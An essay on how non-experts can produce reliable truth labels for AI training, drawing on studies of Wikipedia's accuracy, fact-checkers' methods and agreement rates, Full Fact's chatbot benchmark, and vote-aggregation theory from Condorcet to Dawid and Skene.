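The best-known study of Wikipedia's accuracy is *Internet Encyclopaedias Go Head to Head* (2005), by the journalist Jim Giles and colleagues at the journal Nature. They sent specialists pairs of science articles from Wikipedia and Encyclopaedia Britannica without saying which was which. In 42 pairs, the specialists found 162 errors, omissions or misleading statements in Wikipedia and 123 in Britannica, or about four per article against three. They found four serious errors in each encyclopedia. Britannica disputed the method, partly because some specialists had seen only excerpts and counted omissions as errors.

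Two later studies checked Wikipedia's information about drugs. Clauson and colleagues (2008), in *Scope, Completeness, and Accuracy of Drug Information in Wikipedia*, looked up 80 questions in Wikipedia and in a professional drug database. Wikipedia answered 40% of them and the database 82.5%. The researchers found no factual errors in Wikipedia's answers, but it answered none of the questions about dosage. Kräenbring and colleagues (2014), in *Accuracy and Completeness of Drug Information in Wikipedia*, compared articles on 100 drugs with standard pharmacology textbooks. The articles agreed with the textbooks 99.7% of the time and covered about 84% of what the textbooks did.

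Wikipedia's drug articles thus contained few errors but left a lot out, as one would expect from rules that let editors delete unsourced statements. Many editors of medical articles are health professionals, so these results don't show that novices wrote the accurate parts. The studies are also old and covered well-known subjects that attract careful editors.

Baigutanova and colleagues found that the share of sentences needing a citation but lacking one fell by 20 percentage points over a decade. More than half of the sentences that need a citation now have one, but many still don't. References to non-authoritative sources stayed below 1% of the total. The researchers identified these sources from the perennial sources list, so the figure mainly shows that editors follow their own ratings and provides little evidence about whether those ratings are right.

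There is better evidence of a political lean in the sources that editors cite. *Polarization and Reliability of News Sources in Wikipedia* (Yang and Colavizza, 2022) found a moderate but systematic preference for liberal news outlets in a dataset of nearly 30 million citations. The preference remained after adjusting for the outlets' factual reliability, so editors' avoidance of inaccurate outlets doesn't fully explain it. But this adjustment depends on somebody's reliability ratings, and Wikipedia's editors distrust some of the organizations that produce them. They rate Ad Fontes Media, which publishes a well-known chart of media bias, as generally unreliable. A preference for liberal outlets also doesn't show that the statements citing them are false or slanted.

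The political scientist Steinsson (2023), in *Rule Ambiguity, Institutional Clashes, and Population Loss*, studied how editors' reading of the neutrality rule changed. Early on, many took it to mean that an article on a pseudoscience should give its supporters and critics similar treatment. Others argued neutrality meant following the best sources, even if the article then called a belief false. The second group won a series of disputes. Losing editors became discouraged and left, or others forced them out, which made the next dispute easier for the winners.

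Steinsson concludes that Wikipedia became much more reliable as a result. He also finds that it gained a reputation for leaning liberal in American politics. His account makes consensus on Wikipedia harder to interpret, because some of the people who would have disagreed no longer edit it.

### Moving the judgment to the sources

A novice editor can't tell whether 10 milligrams is the right dose of a drug, but can usually find out whether a textbook gives that dose, whether its publisher is respected and whether other textbooks give the same one. Under Wikipedia's rules, editors answer these easier questions instead of judging the dose themselves.

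Editors then face the difficult judgment of whether to trust the source, for which they have several of the kinds of evidence Goldman lists. A newspaper has a name, a reputation among other journalists, an owner with known interests and a long record of published stories. Rating sources also saves work, because one decision about Healthline applies to thousands of statements that editors would otherwise examine one at a time.

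But editors can only judge a source's track record if they know which of its stories were true, and they mostly learn that from other sources they already trust. An outlet that regularly contradicts those sources will look unreliable, even when it is right. A developer that scores annotators against its own gold labels has the same problem. Errors sometimes come to light in other ways, such as when a newspaper retracts a story, a court examines the evidence, or a forecast fails. On subjects where this rarely happens, the ratings depend more on which sources editors trusted initially.

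In *Toward an Epistemology of Wikipedia* (2008), the philosopher Don Fallis argued that Wikipedia's reliability compares well with that of the free websites people would otherwise use. He added that a source can also be valuable for how much people learn from it, how quickly they learn and how many people it reaches. His argument is a good reason to read Wikipedia but is less help in choosing training labels, because a developer could pay for better sources than the average free website.

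An RfC also gives a rating practical authority, which means the rating settles what editors will do even if it is wrong. Editors who think the Fox News decision was a mistake still have to follow it or argue for a new one. A rating has epistemic authority only if it also gives people reason to believe the source is accurate.

### What an annotation project could copy

Developers could adopt several of these rules without much trouble. They could require anyone who labels a factual claim as correct to cite a source that directly supports it, and leave claims without such a source unlabeled. They could also set stricter source requirements for medicine and rate each source separately for each subject. Niwa and colleagues' list of approved websites was a step toward such rules, but one research team chose it. Annotators would need a way to challenge a rating, and developers would have to publish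 the reasons for it if they wanted outsiders to challenge it too.

Wikipedia's public argument would be harder for AI developers to copy. In the earlier example, eight annotators who didn't know the dose of lisinopril could outvote the two who did. On a Wikipedia discussion page, those two could link to the prescribing information, and the others could read it and change their minds. Annotators who work separately don't get this chance. A developer could let them see each other's sources before they make a final choice, although they might then start agreeing with whoever sounds most confident.

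Wikipedia's editors also have no deadline. If they can't settle a question today, someone may find a better source next year, and in the meantime they can describe the disagreement or leave the point out. By contrast, the Google rater the Guardian quoted had 15 minutes. Unlimited time doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a false statement can sit in an obscure article for years before anyone with the right knowledge reads it.

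When a Wikipedia editor fixes an error, the next reader sees the correction, but correcting a label doesn't change a model already trained on it. The developer has to find the affected labels and then retrain the model. Recording the source behind each label would make them much easier to find. If a health website turned out to be as unreliable as Healthline, the developer could find every label that relied on it and have someone recheck those claims.

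Discussion takes time, which limits how far a developer could apply Wikipedia's process. The ADL decision took two months, and a training set like WebGPT's contains thousands of comparisons. Developers can't debate every comparison, but they could debate the reliability of a source that many labels depend on.

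## How fact-checking organizations reach a verdict

Fact-checking organizations publish verdicts on whether claims already in circulation are true, whereas Wikipedia's editors can leave a claim out of an article if nobody finds a good source for it. Most fact-checking staff are journalists, who are usually novices in subjects such as economics or medicine. But they have more time than a paid annotator, and they can phone people with questions.

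*Deciding What's True* (Graves, 2013) is a study of three leading American fact-checkers: FactCheck.org, PolitiFact and the Washington Post's Fact Checker column. In 2011 Graves attended training sessions at PolitiFact and FactCheck.org, and he wrote one of PolitiFact's checks.

### One check, from claim to rating

In 2011 Michele Bachmann, a Republican congresswoman, said in a radio interview that families were paying 29% more for their Memorial Day barbecues because of President Obama's economic policies. Graves describes how a new PolitiFact reporter checked the claim.

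PolitiFact's staff and interns keep a spreadsheet of possible claims to check, mostly from transcripts of speeches and political programs. *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) lists the criteria PolitiFact uses to choose among them: whether a statement rests on a verifiable fact, seems misleading, is significant, is likely to be repeated, and would make a typical person wonder if it is true. Many political statements fail the verifiability test. Graves spent a day reading transcripts of Glenn Beck's Fox News show, in which Beck linked the American left to Islamists, but found nothing PolitiFact could check because Beck had hedged his theory until it amounted to an opinion.

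Bachmann's claim passed because it included a number. PolitiFact requires its reporters to contact the speaker and encourages them to do so first, but Bachmann's staff didn't reply. The speaker has the burden of proof, and reporters can use even bad evidence to work out where to look. When Mitt Romney blamed Bill Clinton for cutting the military, his staff sent PolitiFact a budget page showing that the cuts had begun under the previous president, a Republican.

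The reporter kept searching online and found a New York Post article from a few weeks earlier with the 29% figure in its headline. He interviewed its author and learned that the newspaper had calculated the figure from food prices in New York City. He then redid the calculation, ingredient by ingredient, with national prices from the Consumer Price Index, and got an increase of 10%. Economists he interviewed suggested that White House policy had little to do with even that increase.

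A PolitiFact reporter proposes a rating, and three editors vote on it. The possible ratings are "True," "Mostly True," "Half True," "Mostly False," "False" and "Pants on Fire," the last for claims that are both false and ridiculous. PolitiFact rated Bachmann's claim "False." It also publishes a list of every document and interview behind a check and bans anonymous sources.

An annotator who only had to judge whether a source supported the claim could have approved the 29% figure, because a newspaper had printed it. The reporter found the error by asking how the newspaper had arrived at its number, which took persistence and some arithmetic but very little knowledge of economics.

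### How fact-checkers choose their experts

The reporter relied on economists to judge whether Obama's policies had raised food prices. PolitiFact told its trainees to use "the most unbiased sources we can find," which in practice meant government data whenever possible. FactCheck.org gave its interns a four-page list of trusted websites, nearly all belonging to government agencies such as the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

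These rules mostly use what Goldman calls evidence about interests and biases. A nonpartisan agency has less reason than a campaign to exaggerate a number, and a journalist can see that without being able to judge the agency's methods. But the agency also decides what the number measures. An intern who asked why FactCheck.org counted only "nonfarm" jobs was told that everyone uses that standard. Following a convention is sensible for a novice and makes figures comparable, but people still argue about whether the official rate understates unemployment. A check that relies on that rate shows that a claim matches the agency's definition.

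Sometimes an expert can explain the evidence well enough for a fact-checker to judge it himself. In 2011 John Boehner, the Republican Speaker of the House, said the Obama administration was preparing 219 regulations that would each cost the economy more than $100 million. Glenn Kessler of the Washington Post traced the figure to an opinion article by a regulation expert who had served in the Bush administration. She took him through the government list she had used. Kessler saw that some of the rules had been on it since before Obama took office, and that many counted as "major" because they would bring $100 million in benefits or economic activity. He didn't have to decide how far to trust her, because anyone who knew where to look could see this too.

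Readers can redo the barbecue arithmetic from PolitiFact's list of sources, but they can't tell whether the listed economists' views on what caused a price rise are typical of their profession. Fact-checkers could help by stating how many experts they contacted and how they chose them.

Graves's later paper, *Anatomy of a fact check* (2017), analyzes a check he produced himself. He argues that when the institutions that usually settle a question are themselves in dispute, fact-checkers can't simply compare a claim with the facts, so they judge how well the available evidence fits together. This is a reasonable method for a novice, though sources can also fit together because they all repeat the same mistake.

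Many organizations sign a code of principles written by the International Fact-Checking Network, which belongs to the Poynter Institute, an American journalism nonprofit. The British charity Full Fact helped develop the code in 2016. According to Full Fact's *International networks*, signatories promise to apply the same standard to every claim, not to concentrate on one side, and to take no policy position on the issues they check. They must also give readers the means to verify their findings. Other commitments cover funding, methods and the open correction of mistakes.

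The network assesses organizations before accepting them, which makes it something like one of Goldman's meta-experts. Its approval is evidence that a fact-checker works carefully and openly, but the promises are about procedure and don't show how often the fact-checker's verdicts have turned out to be right.

### Claims that may have no verdict

Uscinski and Butler (2013), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, object that fact-checkers rate statements that can't be rated. Some of these statements contain several facts but get a single verdict, and others are predictions about events that haven't happened yet. They think fact-checkers wrongly assume that facts are unambiguous, which leaves no room for genuine political debate about them.

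Bachmann's claim has at least two parts: that barbecues cost 29% more and that Obama's policies were the reason. PolitiFact could safely rate it "False" because the number was wrong, whatever the cause. If prices had risen 29%, a single rating would have had to cover both a correct figure and a disputed explanation, and readers couldn't have told from it which part the editors doubted.

Graves's own check for PolitiFact was about a prediction. Mitch Daniels, then governor of Indiana, had said that interest on the national debt would exceed national security spending "in a few years." His press secretary cited White House estimates that interest would pass the current defense budget by the end of the decade. Graves could see that Daniels had stretched his evidence, because the end of the decade was further off than "a few years" and national security covers more than the defense budget. A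 fact-checker in 2011 could show that the estimates didn't support the prediction as worded, but couldn't know whether it would come true. Like Goldman's eclipse, the prediction became easy to check once the years had passed.

Amazeen (2015), in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, replied that Uscinski and Butler had generalized too far from examples drawn partly from organizations that don't check facts regularly or consistently. She also presented a study in which fact-checkers' verdicts were highly consistent with one another. Uscinski (2015), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naïve)*, answered that fact-checkers might agree because they share political biases. He added that she had ignored the difference between verifiable facts and claims about the future or contested causes.

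Uscinski is right that agreement alone doesn't establish accuracy, since five annotators can all choose the same wrong drug dose. His point about causes is weaker if it covers every causal claim. A fact-checker can safely rate "Smoking causes lung cancer" true because researchers can test it and agree on the result. Causal claims are harder to rate when specialists can't test them well or still dispute them.

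PolitiFact rates some claims that can be only partly checked. A commentary from AEI, a conservative American think tank, criticizes it for rating Donald Trump's statement that he had stopped six wars "Mostly False", and treats the rating as a difference of opinion about the evidence. Checking the statement fully would require knowing what would have happened without Trump. A reporter can more easily check whether there were six wars and whether the fighting stopped. Separate verdicts on the number of wars and on Trump's role, with "experts disagree" as an option, would answer much of Uscinski and Butler's criticism.

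### How often fact-checkers agree

Estimates of agreement between fact-checkers range from mediocre to almost perfect. Much of the difference comes from which claims researchers compare and how they treat the rating scales.

*Checking how fact-checkers check* (Lim, 2018) compared PolitiFact with the Washington Post's Fact Checker and found that only one in ten statements were checked by both. The two agreed fairly well on obvious truths and outright falsehoods, but much less on statements in the "Half True" to "Mostly False" range.

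A 2017 draft of Lim's study had reported a Cohen's kappa of 0.52, according to Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017). Kappa measures how much better two raters do than chance:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two fact-checkers each rate 80% of claims false and 20% true, they would agree 68% of the time by chance (0.8² + 0.2²), so a kappa of 0.52 would mean they actually agreed on about 85% of claims. If they used the two verdicts equally often, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same kappa would mean they agreed on 76%.

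The draft also reported that 14 of 70 shared statements (20%) had received "two completely opposite ratings." Poynter (2017) found no case in the underlying table where one organization had rated a claim true and the other false. Lim had converted both scales to five steps, then split them into two halves. The Post rates misleading claims from one to four "Pinocchios." Two Pinocchios fell in the true half and PolitiFact's "Mostly False" fell in the false half, so a claim with those two ratings counted as a complete contradiction even though the ratings are adjacent on the five-step scale. Poynter runs the fact-checkers' network and so has an interest in defending them, but readers can verify its point from Lim's figures.

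The earlier work in which Amazeen found high consistency treated all degrees of inaccuracy as the same. This removes most chances to disagree, because "Mostly False" and "Pants on Fire" count as one verdict.

Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *“Fact-checking” fact checkers*, used software to find claims that both Snopes and PolitiFact had checked between 2016 and 2022. Out of Snopes's 11,639 checks, 749 had a match. How often the organizations agreed on these depends on the definition:

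| What counts as agreement | Share of matched claims |
|---|---|
| Exactly the same rating | 69.6% |
| The same verdict after merging "True" with "Mostly True" and "False" with "Mostly False" | 74.2% |
| No real contradiction once the researchers had read the checks | 99.9% |

The researchers read all 228 pairs with different ratings. In 98 of them, the difference came from Snopes's more detailed scale, which has labels such as "Miscaptioned" and "Satire." In 57, the software had matched claims that weren't the same, such as "five people died" in the January 6 Capitol riot and "only one person died" that day. In another 59, the two organizations differed in focus. Both found that members of Congress had not given themselves a 21% pay raise, for example, but PolitiFact softened its rating to "Mostly False" because members' office budgets had gone up.

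In 13 cases the verdicts differed because one organization had checked the claim before the other. Snopes gave an "Unproven" rating to the claim that the rapper DMX had taken a COVID-19 vaccine days before his heart attack, and PolitiFact rated the claim "False" three days later. The organizations truly contradicted each other in one case, over whether Ben Carson had meant only illegal immigrants when he wrote that "anyone" caught in voter fraud should lose their citizenship.

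The 99.9% figure is too high for anyone who wants to use the ratings as gold labels, because a training set would contain the rating without the article that explains it. After mismatched claims and pairs with incompatible labels are excluded, the two organizations gave identical ratings to 521 of 594 claims, or about 88%. Even that may be a little high, because the researchers read only the pairs that disagreed, and some of the 521 may also pair different claims that both happened to be false.

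Markowitz and colleagues found much more overlap in what fact-checkers choose to check. Of 513 statements by President Trump that PolitiFact had rated "Half True" or worse, 77% were also in a Washington Post database. The Post had tried to record every false or misleading statement Trump made in office and had collected more than 30,000, so its database was likely to include most of PolitiFact's. Where the researchers could compare how severely the two organizations rated a statement, the correlation was only moderate, at 0.45.

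They also report near-complete agreement on whether statements were false, but the Post's database contained no statements the Post considered true, so it could hardly contradict PolitiFact's negative ratings. A random sample of 100 PolitiFact checks provides better evidence. FactCheck.org had covered 21 of the statements and Snopes eight, and neither disagreed with PolitiFact on any of them. The four researchers also checked ten statements themselves without consulting any fact-checker. They all reached the same verdict on eight, and on the other two, one researcher thought the evidence was too ambiguous to be certain.

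This partly answers Uscinski, because the researchers went back to the evidence instead of comparing published ratings. But ten statements is a very small sample, and academics may share journalists' biases. Fact-checkers also read each other, so their verdicts aren't always independent. PolitiFact's article on DMX, for example, cited the one from Snopes.

A developer could therefore be fairly confident in a plain "False" from one of these organizations, but shouldn't rely much on the difference between "Half True" and "Mostly False." It would also have to account for which claims they choose to check. Lee and colleagues found that only 11% of PolitiFact's checks ended in "True" or "Mostly True," because its reporters look for statements that sound wrong. A model trained on those verdicts alone might learn to rate political claims in general as unlikely to be true.

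### After Meta's US program

For eight years, fact-checkers' verdicts also affected what Americans saw on social media. Facebook began working with outside fact-checkers in December 2016. If they debunked a viral post, Facebook showed it to fewer people (Poynter, 2018). Only signatories of the network's code could take part. At its peak, the program used more than 90 organizations, according to Tech Policy Press' *Some facts about fact checking*. Meta, as the company is now called, wanted them to focus on clear hoaxes.

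In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end the program in the United States. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said fact-checkers had been too politically biased. The company replaced the program with Community Notes, in which ordinary users write and rate corrections.

The agreement studies don't settle whether Zuckerberg was right. Fact-checkers agree most about clear hoaxes, which suggests that most of the individual verdicts were sound. But an organization whose verdicts are all correct can still be biased if it looks for errors mainly on one side. In 2011, a political scientist analyzed a year of PolitiFact's checks and found that it had checked Democrats and Republicans at about the same rate. Equal numbers don't prove fairness, because one party may make more false claims than the other in a given year.

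Since Meta's decision, an American fact-checker's verdict no longer limits how far a post spreads on Facebook, but the decision gave no new reason to think the verdicts less accurate. It has probably reduced the number of verdicts, because the platforms also helped pay for the work. The Duke Reporters' Lab, which tracks fact-checkers around the world, cites a survey of more than 100 organizations in which three-quarters described themselves as financially vulnerable or in crisis. More than a third had cut staff the year before. The lab's *2026 census* (2026) found that losses were continuing but that most projects had survived. The Dispatch, a conservative site that had promised to carry on without Meta's program, had published almost nothing in its fact-checking section since the previous October.

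### Full Fact's test of chatbots

Some fact-checkers now check AI models as well as politicians. In 2026 Full Fact began asking several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Over the first ten weeks, each model would have given about 1,540 answers.

Full Fact's staff wrote a benchmark answer to each question, which served as the gold label, and annotated the chatbots' responses by hand. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* gives the five criteria:

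- Factuality: whether the claims are accurate and represent the evidence correctly.
- Transparency: whether the chatbot cites good sources, admits uncertainty and separates fact from opinion.
- Timeliness: whether the information is current, and whether the model recognizes when its knowledge may be out of date.
- Consistency: whether it gives materially the same answer on different days and to different wordings.
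- Civic responsibility: whether answers on democratically important questions are balanced and avoid amplifying misinformation.

Many of the answers were accurate, and no model repeated the central falsehood behind any of the more sensitive civic questions. Most errors were subtler. Chatbots sometimes presented an outdated figure or policy as current, and several gave a single answer to questions where the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. For example, saying that British patients have to pay for prescriptions would be right for many adults in England but wrong for the rest of the UK. The models were also uneven in citing sources and, in a handful of cases, gave inconsistent answers.

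A general annotator could easily miss both of the main errors. A real source supports the answer about prescriptions, and someone living in England might recognize it as correct from experience. To mark it wrong, an annotator has to know that the question has more than one answer. Full Fact's staff deal with British policy every day, so they are much closer to being experts on these questions than most people who rate chatbots for a living.

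A gold label can also become outdated. If a benefit rate changes in April, grading against a label that was correct in March will penalize a model for giving the new figure. Anyone who reuses labels on subjects like this needs to record when each was last checked.

A novice can judge a chatbot's consistency without knowing the right answer, because if it gives incompatible answers on Sunday and Monday and the rules haven't changed, at least one is wrong. But a chatbot that makes the same mistake every day would score perfectly on consistency. Civic responsibility depends more on Full Fact's own values than the other criteria do, because people who agree on the facts about asylum support can still disagree about what a balanced answer includes.

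Full Fact published its questions and benchmark answers with its analysis, so a company or a critic can dispute a particular one. AI companies have already disputed its methods. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* mentions an earlier trial in 2026, in which chatbots made dozens of major errors when assessing false claims. Full Fact reported that OpenAI objected because the trial had tested its models through a connection meant for software developers, which differs from the ordinary ChatGPT app. Google said that the Gemini models in the trial were out of date and that its website consistently debunked the same claims when the company retested them. Google ran the retest after Full Fact had contacted it about the errors, but the objection is partly fair, because a test of one version of a chatbot may not show what most people see.

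### AI that checks facts

AI can also check facts. In *Manual fact-checking is over*, Caulfield (2026) describes leaving an AI agent to investigate 82 photographs from X overnight. He has been building automated fact-checkers for eight years and had tuned this one on a couple of hundred examples. By morning it had written a check of each photograph, with links to its evidence. He judged the results "far beyond what even one person in a thousand could do."

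One picture supposedly showed Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez as children, buying the video game *San Andreas* in 2004. The agent noticed Xbox copies of the game on a shelf behind them and found an announcement that the Xbox version would not reach North American stores until June 2005. It also found an interview suggesting that Bieber and Gomez met around 2009.

Few human fact-checkers would have thought of the release date, but anyone can confirm it in a minute by following the link. The agent had found evidence that a novice could judge, much as the PolitiFact reporter did when he found where the 29% came from. For claims like this, a reviewer doesn't need to be as good at research as the AI.

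The agent also checked a claim with several parts, for which separate findings were much more informative than a single "False" would have been. A post had used a picture of John F. Kennedy being fastened into a back brace to argue that the brace caused his death. With the help of a watermark test that Caulfield added by hand, the agent reported that someone had made or edited the picture with AI. It also reported that Kennedy did wear a brace, and that its role in his death is disputed, according to a medical review.

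Caulfield writes that the checks still require "human validation," and he expects every fact-checker to be supervising a largely automated process by mid-2027. His examples are impressive, but he chose them himself and doesn't report how many of the 82 checks contained errors. Photographs also suit this method, because the agent can often find the original of a fake. Bachmann's claim about Obama's policies would be harder to check this way, because the reporter had to decide which economists to believe.

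Many of the agent's checks drew on earlier ones, sometimes because a fact-checker had debunked the same photo ten years before. Caulfield considers this normal, since human fact-checkers also spend much of their time finding and reusing old work. But it means some of the agent's verdicts repeat a human judgment, including any mistake in it. A reviewer who sees the agent agree with Snopes should check whether it found new evidence or relied only on Snopes's work.

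## Pooling many lay judgments

Professional fact-checkers are expensive, so a developer with a million claims to label can't send each one to PolitiFact. It's cheaper to show each claim to several lay annotators and keep the majority answer. How well this works depends on how often each annotator is right and whether they make the same mistakes.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet worked out when a majority is more reliable than its members. In the simplest version of his theorem, voters choose between two answers, one of which is correct. Every voter has the same chance of being right, and that chance is above one half. Their errors are also independent, so knowing that one voter is right doesn't help predict whether another is. Under these conditions, the majority becomes more reliable with every two voters added, and its chance of being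 right approaches 100%, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021).

With five annotators, the majority is right if three, four or five of them are:

P(majority right) = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

If five annotators judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 68% of the time. With 101 such annotators, the majority is right about 98% of the time. So enough people who are only slightly better than a coin toss can, in principle, replace an expert.

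Under the same formula, adding annotators makes the majority less accurate if each annotator is usually wrong. If each is right 40% of the time, a majority of five is right about 32% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 2%. The lisinopril question could easily be such a case. In the earlier example of ten annotators who all had to choose, six preferred the longer, wrong answer. An annotator drawn from a large pool with the same mix would be right 40% of the time, so paying for more labels on that question would make the wrong answer more likely to win.

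A large group's majority vote can be wrong on some questions even when annotators' average accuracy is above 50%, because questions differ in difficulty. Suppose annotators are right 70% of the time on four-fifths of the questions, but only 20% of the time on the rest because of a common misconception. Their overall accuracy is 60%, but the majority vote of a very large group would be right on about 80% of the questions, rather than the nearly 100% expected if annotators were 60% accurate on every question. On almost every question in the last fifth, a clear majority would choose the wrong answer.

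Adding people to a vote can also lower accuracy when one voter knows much more than the others. A physician who is right about 95% of drug doses does better alone than in a majority vote with four laypeople who are each right 60% of the time. The vote would be right about 80% of the time, assuming independent errors.

Lahno (2014), in *Challenging the majority rule in matters of truth*, points out another hidden assumption, that a person's "yes" is as trustworthy as their "no." This doesn't hold for the lay readers of medical answers in the study by Shekar and colleagues, who accepted nearly everything and rejected only 13% of the low-accuracy AI answers. If five such readers judged independently and the majority decided, they would reject a low-accuracy answer less than 2% of the time, so pooling would remove most of the few warnings individual readers gave.

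### When everyone reads the same page

Annotators usually work separately and can't see one another's choices, but they can still make the same errors because they rely on the same evidence, have learned the same misconception or struggle with the same confusing instructions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a tempting mistake to think that working separately makes people's errors independent.

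Suppose five annotators look up lisinopril and all open the first search result. If pages like this one are right 80% of the time and everyone copies the figure correctly, the annotators will always agree but will be right only 80% of the time, whether there are five of them or five hundred.

Pooling does help if people sometimes misread the page, but it can't correct errors in the page itself. Suppose each annotator has a 10% chance of misreading it and choosing the opposite answer. One annotator is then right 74% of the time, and a majority of five about 79%. A developer who knew only the 74% figure and put it into Condorcet's formula would expect 89%.

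Dietrich and List (2004) proved in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that as a jury grows, its chance of reaching the correct verdict approaches the probability that the shared evidence isn't misleading. They think the result applies to every courtroom and many panels of experts, and it probably applies to many annotation tasks too.

A developer could therefore gain more by having annotators use independent sources than by hiring more of them.

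### Whether a follower's agreement counts

Goldman similarly asks whether a novice should side with one of two rivals because most experts do. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, so a thousand followers are no more convincing than the guru alone.

He proves this with Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a degree of belief on new evidence. How strongly evidence supports a claim H depends on how much more likely the evidence is if H is true than if it is false. When two people, X and Y, both believe H, this ratio is the product of two others:

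- how likely X is to believe H if it is true, divided by how likely X is to believe it if it is false
- how likely Y is to agree with X's belief if H is true, divided by how likely Y is to agree if H is false

If X is right 80% of the time, the first ratio is 0.8/0.2, or 4, which would raise a novice's confidence in H from 50% to 80%. If Y is equally reliable and judges independently, the second ratio is also 4, so the combined ratio is 16 and the novice's confidence rises to about 94%. But if Y blindly follows X, Y is certain to agree with X whether or not H is true, so the second ratio is 1 and the novice's confidence stays at 80%.

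This holds even if Y copies X only some of the time. Someone who goes along with X 40% of the time, whether X is right or wrong, also has a ratio of 1. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. Y's agreement adds evidence only if Y is more likely to agree when X is right than when X is wrong. That could happen if Y reached the belief separately, such as through another experiment, or examined X's reasons and would probably have noticed a mistake.

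An annotator can look for the dose in a source that doesn't depend on the first page, or read that page closely enough to notice that its figure is for patients already taking the drug. If they only copy the number, their label adds nothing to the label of the person who copied it before them.

Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, rejects the principle behind this argument, that someone whose opinion depends entirely on another person's can never add support to it. He thinks the choice of whom to follow can itself be informative. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, describe his example of sensible people who know a weather forecaster's record and repeat her forecasts without being able to check them. They would be poor forecasters themselves, but they may be good judges of forecasters, so a stranger who learns that they trust her has more reason to believe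 her. Coady objects that the formal argument assumes a novice's estimate of an expert stays fixed, when learning that someone else trusts the expert can raise it.

Alexandra (2014), reviewing Coady's 2012 book *What to Believe Now*, finds this persuasive in the case of climate science. Even if most climate scientists took their view of global warming from a few colleagues, they would be well placed to know which colleagues to believe.

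Barnett's *Belief Dependence* explains what is right about the objection without giving up the principle. In his example, Chad decides that Beth is reliable and copies her answer in a logic exam. His copying gives an onlooker evidence for the answer only by revealing that he trusts her. It adds nothing if the onlooker already knew that, since Chad's good opinion of Beth would support her answer just as much if he had missed the exam.

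Barnett's test is whether the onlooker could have predicted the agreement. It also applies to people who have never heard of each other. In another of his examples, millions of people tell male chickens from female ones by the same method, which is right 90% of the time and which nobody misapplies. Their unanimous verdict is 90% reliable, the same as one person's. Likewise, if annotators all assume that the more detailed answer is correct, their agreement is no more reliable than one annotator's judgment, even if each came up with the assumption alone.

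Developers should record why annotators trusted a source, because the labels alone don't show the reason. If five people choose the same hospital's page after comparing it with others, their agreement is some evidence that the page is good, but if they choose it because it was the top search result, the developer learns only what the search engine ranks first.

### Estimating error rates without gold labels

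Majority voting gives every annotator the same weight, which wastes information if some are much more accurate than others. A developer could measure their accuracy with gold labels, but those require someone who knows the answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, found a way to estimate accuracy without gold labels. They were studying medical records, where several observers may record different answers for a patient and nobody knows the true one.

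Their method works because accurate people agree with each other more often than inaccurate people do. Suppose annotators A, B and C label a large number of claims as true or false. Assume that their errors are independent and that each of them is equally likely to err on true and false claims. If two annotators have accuracies p and q, and agree on a share a of the claims, then:

2a − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1)

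Say A and B agree on 74% of the claims, A and C on 58%, and B and C on 56%. That gives three equations with three unknowns, which can be solved without knowing whether any of the claims are true. One solution is that A is right 90% of the time, B 80% and C 60%.

These accuracies determine how much each vote should count. When A disagrees with both B and C, A's accuracy gives odds of 9 to 1 in favor of A's answer, while the accuracies of B and C together give odds of 4 × 1.5, or 6 to 1, in favor of theirs. A is therefore more likely to be right, by 9 to 6, although a majority vote would choose B and C's answer.

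Real data sets have more annotators, and each person may err more on some answers than on others, so software finds the solution by repetition. Documentation from Toloka's *crowdkit.aggregation.classification.dawid skene.DawidSkene*, a tool from a data-labeling company, describes two alternating steps:

1. Use the current estimates of the annotators' error rates to work out how probable each label is for each item.
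2. Use those probabilities to estimate each annotator's error rates again.

The software usually starts from something like a majority vote and stops when its estimates barely change. Because it estimates separate error rates for true and false items, it can handle the lopsided judgments of Shekar's lay readers, who rejected 13% of low-accuracy answers and 5% of high-accuracy ones. A rejection from these readers is therefore stronger evidence than an acceptance. If the two kinds of answer are equally common, an answer that four readers accept and one rejects has about a 65% chance of being low-accuracy, even though it would pass a majority vote.

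But the three equations have a second solution. A, B and C would agree exactly as often if they were right 10%, 20% and 40% of the time. You can't tell from agreement alone whether a group is mostly right or mostly wrong, so the method has to assume it is mostly right. Grundmann makes a similar point about experts: among badly biased people, agreement is a sign of falsehood, so a novice needs some other reason to think a group is reliable before counting its votes.

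Shared errors cause more trouble in practice. Suppose four annotators take their drug doses from one website, which is wrong 20% of the time, and the fifth is a pharmacist who is always right. The four always agree, and the pharmacist contradicts them whenever the website is wrong. The method will estimate that the four are nearly perfect and that the pharmacist is right only 80% of the time. It will also assign high confidence to the website's mistakes. A plain four-to-one vote would be better, because a developer might send some of the split votes for review.

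Researchers have extended Dawid and Skene's model to allow for difficult items and different kinds of skill. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) reports that most of these extensions still assume that annotators' errors are independent once the model accounts for such factors. The paper models the dependence between errors directly.

The effective number of votes is a common measure of how much correlated errors weaken a panel. If n judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they are worth about n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.44 count as two. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) studied a panel of AI models and found that established ways of combining votes couldn't recover the accuracy lost to correlated errors. AI judges often share training data, so their errors may be more alike than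 people's, but five people who use the same search engine have a milder version of the problem.

### Lay readers and professional fact-checkers

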